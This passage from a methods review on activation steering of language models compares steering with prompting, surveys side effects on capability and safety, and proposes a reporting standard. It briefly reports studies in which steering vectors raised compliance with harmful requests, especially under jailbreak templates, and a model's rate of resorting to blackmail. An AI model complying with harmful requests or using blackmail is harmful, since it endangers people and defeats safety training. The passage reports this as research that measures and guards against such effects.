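The SAE feature lost more in relevance than it gained in concept expression, and the difference of means was not much better. Prompting also reduced relevance, since the fixed sentence often pulled replies away from the question. A-PSR's losses on relevance and fluency look mild, at 0.10 and 0.05 of the scale's length, both below its composite loss of 0.12. Most of its damage must therefore have been on the other nine measures, which AxBench doesn't include. This comparison is rough because the composite covers more concepts.

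Giving eleven measures equal weight is arbitrary, so the study repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method both expressed the concept more strongly than the concept-specific prompt and degraded the measured abilities less. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

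On the smaller model, some steering vectors slightly raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Averaging over both directions would have hidden these effects.

### Choosing a strength under a cost limit

*How Far Can You Steer?* set an acceptable capability loss, then looked for the strongest steering within it. It tested seven CAA behaviours on four chat models, both adding and subtracting each vector, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, it chose the layer by its effect on behaviour. Among the strengths that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, it then chose the one with the largest effect. It fixed these settings and tested them on new questions.

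| Allowed loss | Cases with an acceptable strength above zero | Cases that passed both new tests | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

The paper reports a survival rate of 37.5% (9 of 24) at the 1-point limit, excluding the 32 cases in which the best choice was not to steer. Most failures came from the capability test, since the behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases.

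The 3-point results are a better guide to real damage than the 1-point results, because passing the 1-point limit depends partly on sample size. A setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.6 points. The lower end would typically be 1.1 points below zero, so the setting would fail the 1-point limit.

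Even those settings reduced performance elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the limit didn't cover, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and the increase was closely linked to steering strength. For comparison, the average gain in the target behaviour was 12.4 points of answer probability across all the settings the study selected.

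MMLU was often the first of the three protected tests to reach the limit on Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag was often first on the other models. A paper that reports only MMLU, as many do, could miss the ability that declines most.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, look for side effects within safety itself. They steered three small chat models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods, and measured what happened on the rest of 17 datasets. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square change on everything they weren't steering:

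E = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring removes the sign, so E counts an improvement as much as a loss of the same size. It therefore measures how far the effects of steering spread rather than how much harm they did.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgments, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. The direction of these changes was hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. One variant of this steering made Llama more biased and partly willing to comply with harmful requests.

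That last result seems to contradict the mathematics losses above. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues normally discarded any vector that changed replies to ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Their reasoning tests were also multiple choice, so the model wrote little before answering. Multiple-choice scores also fell less than scores on written solutions in *How Far Can You Steer?*, and this may be because errors accumulate as a steered model writes.

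### Harmful compliance under unrelated vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested CAA vectors for nine behaviours, none of them refusal, on six chat models. It measured the share of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with, both when the requests were plain and when they were placed inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the vector, steering raised this share by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

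The paper's opening example, in which a self-awareness vector alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 4% to 42%, is an extreme case. The average change for that model over all vectors and strengths was 3.3 percentage points on plain requests, and 20.6 and 15.6 points with the two templates.

A vector's name was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy vectors generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect, but vectors for coordination with other AIs lowered it. A vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction (the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests) predicted its effect better. With one template, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, though each estimate rests on only nine vectors. There was no random-vector control, but the effects largely reversed when the vector was subtracted, which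 general damage to the model can't easily explain.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues argue that lost capability isn't the cause either, because scores on MMLU and TriviaQA were "virtually unchanged" and typically moved less than 5%. Their results don't support this for every model. On Llama 2 7B, MMLU accuracy fell in all six steered conditions, from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 46.1% to as high as 58.4%.

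The scores also give reason to doubt that these tests could detect damage from steering. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20 points below the smaller 3B model from the same family, which suggests that many of its answers were in a form the scoring didn't recognise. Gemma's unsteered MMLU score was 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had almost no room to fall, and a stable score under steering would not show that the model was undamaged. In all four Qwen models, TriviaQA accuracy was identical to one decimal place under every vector, which is surprising for vectors that changed MMLU scores and refusals.

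Safety tests of steered models need to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested methods that make models less likely to refuse harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and their refusals of directly harmful requests, but became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

Much of the damage may come from steering where it isn't needed. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on models whose system prompt told them to be dishonest or dismissive. For each token, they measured how far the activation h lies along the unit-length steering direction v, a number ρ. A classifier supplies the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations, and one of their methods edits only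 the tokens on the wrong side of it:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

At α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary, so a token that is only slightly on the wrong side gets only a slight push. Uniform addition and the selective methods all restored much of the honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B, but the selective methods preserved general capabilities better and produced much less repetition in long conversations.

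This is good evidence that uniform addition does unnecessary damage. But honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 out of 100, so the methods didn't all move the model equally far. Comparing the damage at equal honesty scores would show whether a method does less harm because it targets better or because it steers less. The rule also works only for behaviours that the model can get wrong token by token, so it suits honesty better than a request to mention bridges.

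Conditional steering is similarly selective, but it is switched on or off for whole prompts. Siu and colleagues found that it kept the full effect of steering towards harmful compliance while reducing entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts for which steering was meant to stay off.

It may be possible to remove a steering vector's harm to safety while keeping its intended effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors before adding them, but this reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. A 2026 workshop paper listed by MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, instead uses optimisation to find the direction to remove. It reports that removing this single direction restores safety, even against types of attack not used to find it,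 and preserves the intended effect with minimal loss of usefulness. If this result holds, developers could repair existing vectors instead of abandoning them. The repair would not prevent losses in mathematics or fluency, which may have other causes.

### Audit items

To show that steering has few side effects, an evaluation has to apply its baselines and controls to the side effects as well as to the target behaviour.

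| Audit item | Sprejer and colleagues | *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | *How Far Can You Steer?* | Li, Fastowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Yes, though the abstract counts losses from the prompted score | Yes, for every measure | Yes, on the same questions | Yes, but implausibly low for two models |
| Prompting baseline | Yes | Yes, two kinds of prompt | None | None |
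| Control direction | None | Difference of means after a random split | Three kinds, for behaviour but not for costs | None |
| Grading method | Answer matching, and GPT-4o-mini for behaviour and coherence | Automatic tests and two model judges | Answer probabilities and accuracy, and GPT-5.6 Sol for free text | GPT-4o-mini for compliance, accuracy for capability |
| Check of the judge against people | None | None of its own, relies on AxBench's | None | None |
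| Exact model | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, chat versions | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, chat versions | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 3B to 32B, chat versions |
| Off-target cost | Accuracy and coherence at one strength | Eleven measures over a range of strengths | Three protected tests and two unprotected ones | Two capability tests, for three of the nine vectors |

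## What the cases share and a minimum reporting standard

The eight cases include 20 studies with audit entries. The table shows how many of these studies report each item for their main steering result. "In part" means that a study reports the item for only some of its models or tests, or omits a figure that readers need.

| Case | Studies | Unsteered baseline | Prompting baseline | Control direction | Grading method | Judge checked against people | Exact model | Off-target cost |
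|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 | 2 | 1 in part | 1 in part | Trained judges, probabilities | 1 in part | 2 | 1 |
| CAA on Llama 2 Chat | 2 | 2 | 1 in part | 0 | Probabilities, model judges | 1, and 1 in part | 2 | 1 |
| AxBench | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Model judge | 1, and 1 in part | 2 | 2 in part |
| Persona and style | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 in part | Model judges | 1 | 2, and 1 in part | 3 in part |
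| Anti-sycophancy audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answer scores, people, model judge | 1 | 1 | 1 in part |
| Evaluation awareness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2, and 1 in part | Model judge, accuracy | 0 | 3 | 1, and 2 in part |
| Base, chat and fine-tuned models | 3 | 2, and 1 in part | 1 in part | 1, and 1 in part | Answer checks, model judges | 1 in part | 3 | 2 in part |
| Capability and safety costs | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1, and 1 in part | Benchmarks, model judges | 0 | 4 | 4 |

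The most common omission is a control direction. Ten studies had none for their main result, and five had one that covered only part of the claim. The ten include Gao and colleagues because the table covers their free-text replication of CAA, which had no control direction, although they used random vectors in their tests with reassigned letters. Nine studies gave no prompting score where one would have made sense. Sixteen used a model judge, and half of those reported no check of their own against human judgments.

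Unclear model names and missing unsteered baselines were rarer. Five studies lack a published unsteered score. One is the GLM-5 replication, for which Smith's news article gives no unsteered rate. The other four used a model judge to grade concepts, traits or styles on a fixed scale. Such scales need a baseline even though they seem to have a natural zero, because an unsteered model can score near the top. When Sprejer and colleagues graded two unsteered Llama models for a professional tone, both scored 4.9 out of 5, probably because exam questions invite formal answers. Reporting a baseline takes only one table row, as in the formatting tests in *Steer Like the LLM*. Its "no steering" rows show that models followed instructions they had never received 6.8% to 11.9% of the time in one table and 1.6% to 7.1% in another.

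Many of the partial entries come from papers that made a comparison, but not for the result that required it. Rivera and Africa used random vectors to test whether a model detects steering, but not to test whether steering makes it comply with harmful requests. Jeong and colleagues had people grade the steered messages but not the prompted messages they compared them with. A paper can therefore mention every audit item and still lack the comparison required to support its main result. Only *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* covers every item that applies to it, and its result was null.

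These counts don't show how often steering papers in general omit an item, because the eight cases are not a random sample. The selection favoured claims that someone had retested, several of the studies are audits, and four set out to measure steering's unwanted side effects.

### Eight items for three kinds of claim

The standard below is this reference's proposal, not an established norm. It applies to each headline claim separately, because different claims need different evidence. A demonstration claim is only that adding a vector to a particular model changes a particular score. A concept claim adds that the vector changes the score by representing a particular concept, such as truthfulness. A practical control claim is that steering is a good way to produce the behaviour in practice.

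| Item to report | Error it catches | Cost | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score under identical settings | Crediting steering with what the model already does | One extra run | All |
| Prompting baseline, tuned with equal effort | Beating a prompt that nobody tried to improve | A prompt search on separate questions | Practical control |
| Several control directions, with their cosine to the vector | Mistaking the effect of any disturbance for the effect of the concept | One run per control | Concept |
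| Exact model and chat template | Comparing scores from different models or prompt formats | A few lines of text | All |
| Judge's version, prompt and blinding, with human grades of steered and unsteered replies | Judge artifacts | Several hundred human grades | Any claim that relies on a judge |
| One measure that uses no model judge | Judge errors that a small human sample misses | Some design work, little computing | Any claim that relies on a judge |
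| Full curve over steering strengths, with off-target costs and the share of replies excluded | Pairing a benefit at one strength with a cost at another, or hiding broken replies | One run per strength for each test | Practical control (the other claims need these figures at the reported strength) |
| Spread across inputs | An average that hides inputs on which steering backfires | No extra runs | All |

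Equal effort means that the prompt and the vector get the same number of attempts on the same tuning questions, and that the final test uses different questions. Suppose ten settings each have a true score of 60%, and a researcher tries each one on a separate set of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average. If only the steering method gets ten attempts and the researcher reports its best tuning score, steering can appear to beat prompting because of this luck.

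The number of control directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If a researcher compares a vector with F families of K controls each and corrects for the F comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is:

p_min = F / (K + 1)

Luo and colleagues first used 100 controls in each of three families. The smallest p-value they could obtain was 0.0297, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They calculated that they needed at least 299 controls per family. At the more common threshold of 0.05, three families would need 59 controls each.

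The record of the model should include its chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a test of whether steering still works under realistic conditions, is a good example. It lists Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat as separate models and uses the official template for each chat model and one custom template for all the base models.

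People need to grade unsteered replies as well as steered ones because a judge that is equally strict or generous with both doesn't distort the difference between them. The judge artifact is:

A = (J₁ − H₁) − (J₀ − H₀)

Here J₁ and H₁ are the average scores that the judge and people give steered replies, and J₀ and H₀ are the same averages for unsteered replies. If every reply gets a yes-or-no grade, people grade n replies of each kind, and they disagree with the judge on a share d of them, then the standard error of the artifact A is roughly √(2d/n). With 10% disagreement, it is 4.5 percentage points for 100 replies of each kind and 2.2 points for 400. Checking 100 of each kind therefore can't rule out a seven-point artifact, which is as large as many reported gains.

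Human checks are usually too small to find modest artifacts, so a measure that doesn't use a judge is a useful second safeguard. It has to measure something close to the claim. Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.30 between the judge's coherence grade for a reply and whether its final answer was right, so a coherence grade is a poor substitute for an accuracy test.

An average score can also be unlike the scores of almost all the replies. The behaviour scores in the same study clustered at 1 and 5, so steering usually either failed completely or succeeded completely. Researchers already have the scores for each input, so they only need to publish the distribution. Measuring how much a result depends on the training examples takes more work. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* did this by rebuilding each vector from five different sets of 24 examples.

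### Comparison with earlier proposals

Pres and colleagues want steering tests to use open-ended text, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons across behaviours and include an informative baseline, namely the unsteered model. They also recommend that researchers state what counts as success in a steered model's text. This would be a sensible addition to any standard, since researchers can easily present either a fluent reply on the wrong topic or an incoherent reply full of the target concept as a partial success.

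The idea of matching evidence to claims follows a table by Gao and colleagues, which distinguishes four claims:

- To show that a target score moved, researchers need random vectors of equal length.
- To show what the vector follows (a meaning, a letter or a position in the list), they need to reassign the answers while keeping the vector fixed.
- To show that control is selective, they need matched situations in which the model should respond differently.
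- To show control over written text, they need free-text replies that they evaluate separately from multiple-choice scores.

Their table specifies what a vector represents more precisely than the proposed standard does. It doesn't cover whether steering is worth using, so it leaves out prompting baselines and off-target effects.

Luo and colleagues set out six steps. Researchers fix the amount of off-target change, set every direction's strength without looking at the behaviour scores, and plot each direction's effect against its cosine with the steering vector. They also measure how closely any controls built from the same examples resemble the vector, and test each part of the claim separately. Before concluding that a vector failed, they check that the test could have detected a direction known to work. A positive claim needs all of these steps except the resemblance and detection checks,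 which are for negative claims.

Their results show why the final check matters. A screen against the 95th percentile of all three control families detected their mixed direction with a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient of the behaviour score, but missed the one with a cosine of 0.15, which had almost as much effect as the real vector. A vector's failure to pass this kind of screen is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing. The proposed standard has no equivalent of the final check, so researchers who report a null result should add one.

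The six steps use a single strength for each direction, while the proposed standard requires a full curve. Matching all directions at one level of disturbance makes the comparison between them fair, and the curve shows whether the conclusion depends on the level chosen.

Wehner and colleagues warn about biased judges and ask researchers to report changes in ability and the variation between results. They also recommend testing on data unlike the training examples, comparing against the best current steering method, using models of several sizes and publishing null results. These four recommendations would improve the literature, but the proposed minimum omits them because they concern how far a finding extends or whether anyone publishes it. Readers can interpret a result from one small model without them, as long as the paper doesn't claim more.

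*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) proposes a five-point checklist for claims that steering has repaired a model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction", so it got every contradictory pair wrong. When they applied a steering vector to only these pairs, the model got them all right.

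The checklist's tests suggest that the vector pushed the model towards a word and did not improve its reasoning. When Yuan and Vlachos added the same vector on questions where the second statement did follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there. Raising only the score of the word "contradiction" produced the same accuracy as the vector on the original questions and on three other reasoning tests. The vector also kept its full effect when they added it only at the final answer, and had none when they added it only while the model wrote out its reasoning.

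However, the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about steering strength. According to the text, strengths up to 0.5 were too weak to help, and strengths of 1.0 or more overrode the model's answers. But in the results table for steering on every question, accuracy on the original benchmark is perfect at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used for the audit. If the table is right, a weaker vector fixed the contradictions without harming the other answers, and the fall to 40.4% came from steering too strongly. Readers can notice this inconsistency only because the paper reports several strengths.

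Two of the checklist's tests are easy enough to run whenever a claim about a concept relies on fixed answer labels. One applies the vector to questions where the opposite answer is correct, much as Luo and colleagues did with users who were right. The other compares the vector's effect with that of directly raising the answer word's score.

None of these five proposals explicitly requires a prompting baseline or a human check of the judge, although several of the researchers ran such checks. Both the baseline and the human check affected conclusions in the cases. Prompting outperformed the simple steering vectors on AxBench, and the human check in the anti-sycophancy audit showed the judge was unreliable.

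### The standard applied to an invented experiment

The hypothetical vector for admitting ignorance raised the share of admissions from 55% to 62%. Suppose the researchers now fill in the reporting standard for this result. All numbers are still invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 55% on 500 questions that the model can't answer, against 62% with steering, using the same random seeds and grader |
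| Prompting baseline | 70%, using the best of ten instructions, with steering also given ten attempts on the same 100 tuning questions |
| Control directions | 39 vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, with an average of 60%, five of them at 62% or higher, and cosines from −0.12 to 0.21 |
| Exact model and template | A named release of a chat model with 8 billion parameters, its official template and no system prompt |
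| Judge | A named version with a published prompt and no information about which replies were steered. People graded 400 replies of each kind, and the judge was 0.5 points more generous to steered ones |
| Measure without a judge | Replies containing "I don't know" or a listed equivalent rose from 41% to 46% |
| Strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | Admissions of 58%, 62%, 66% and 71% |
| Off-target cost at those strengths | Accuracy on answerable questions of 79%, 77%, 70% and 51%, compared with 80% unsteered and 78% with the prompt |
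| Replies excluded as broken | None, none, 1% and 9% |
| Spread across inputs | 60 questions gained an admission, 25 lost one and 415 stayed the same |

The demonstration holds. The net gain of 35 questions is seven percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points after accounting for both runs using the same questions. The judge's slight bias towards steered replies can't easily explain the gain, and the phrase count moved in the same direction.

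The claim that the vector represents uncertainty does not hold. Five of the 39 controls did at least as well as the vector, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(39 + 1), or 0.15. The claim that it offers practical control also fails, because the prompt produced more admissions and did less harm to accuracy on answerable questions.

Excluding broken replies also makes admissions seem to rise from 66% to 71% when the strength doubles from 2 to 4. If those replies count as failures, both figures become 65%. The stronger setting therefore doesn't increase admissions, and it lowers accuracy by 19 points.

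An accurate abstract could say that the vector raised one chat model's rate of admitting ignorance by seven percentage points, that unrelated vectors did nearly as well, and that a prompt did better.

### Objections to the standard

For a small model, meeting the standard takes an ordinary amount of computing. The invented experiment needs about 27,500 replies, of which 19,500 are for the controls. Running the controls on only 100 of the questions, and comparing them with the vector on those same questions, would reduce the total to 11,900 but make the comparison noisier. Sprejer and colleagues generated 9,576 replies per model without any control directions or a strength curve. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested most adjustable methods at 14 strengths, with ten requests for each of 500 concepts, or 70,000 short replies per method and model for the judge alone. Calculating the cosines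 takes almost no computing, since Luo and colleagues provide scripts that recalculate theirs in under a minute without a graphics processor.

Human grading is the larger expense. The three raters in the anti-sycophancy audit gave 4,104 ratings in all. Researchers who can't afford this can choose a task that a program can score, or make only claims that don't depend on a judge.

The objection that controls take too much work is strongest for long audits of frontier models, where a single transcript can take hours to produce and read. Running 39 controls on thousands of such transcripts is impractical. But with nine controls the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, which is weak evidence even when running more isn't feasible. Developers in this position should present their results as demonstrations, not as claims about a concept.

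The standard requires a prompting baseline only for claims of practical control. Interpretability researchers may object that prompting is the wrong comparison for their work, and they are right about claims that concern concepts. As Wehner and colleagues point out, prompting doesn't help researchers interpret a model. But a paper that also recommends its vector as a tool makes a practical claim and needs the prompting baseline.

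Claims about concepts need to be tested against simpler explanations. In the contradiction experiment, the vector did no better than a direct push towards one word, which was the appropriate comparison. Claims about where a model stores a concept face a similar problem. Wehner and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Veitch which found that optimised edits at random places in a model were also very effective. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the concept is stored where the edit was made.

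No control direction is neutral. Random directions produced about a quarter of the real vector's effect in the anti-sycophancy audit, and a vector about a bookshelf changed how often GLM-5 resorted to blackmail. A clearer example comes from the contradiction experiment, in which Yuan and Vlachos built a control by shuffling the success and failure labels. This control turned every "entailment" answer into "contradiction", which looked like a perfect repair, but they found that it still pointed largely along the direction that separates the two answers. Random vectors of the same length changed nothing.

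A control vector with a low cosine similarity to the steering vector may still affect the target concept. Wehner and colleagues cite a study that found 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each steered a model towards writing code, so vectors can have the same effect without pointing in similar directions.

Each kind of control tests a different explanation, so a control can be useful without being neutral. Random vectors show what a general disturbance does, vectors from unrelated sentences show what a typical meaningful direction does, and a direct push towards the answer word shows whether the effect depends on a concept at all. If a control changes behaviour as much as the intended vector does, the measured change is still real, but the researchers have to drop the explanation that the control was meant to test. The standard therefore calls for several controls and their cosines instead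 of a single vector labelled "random".
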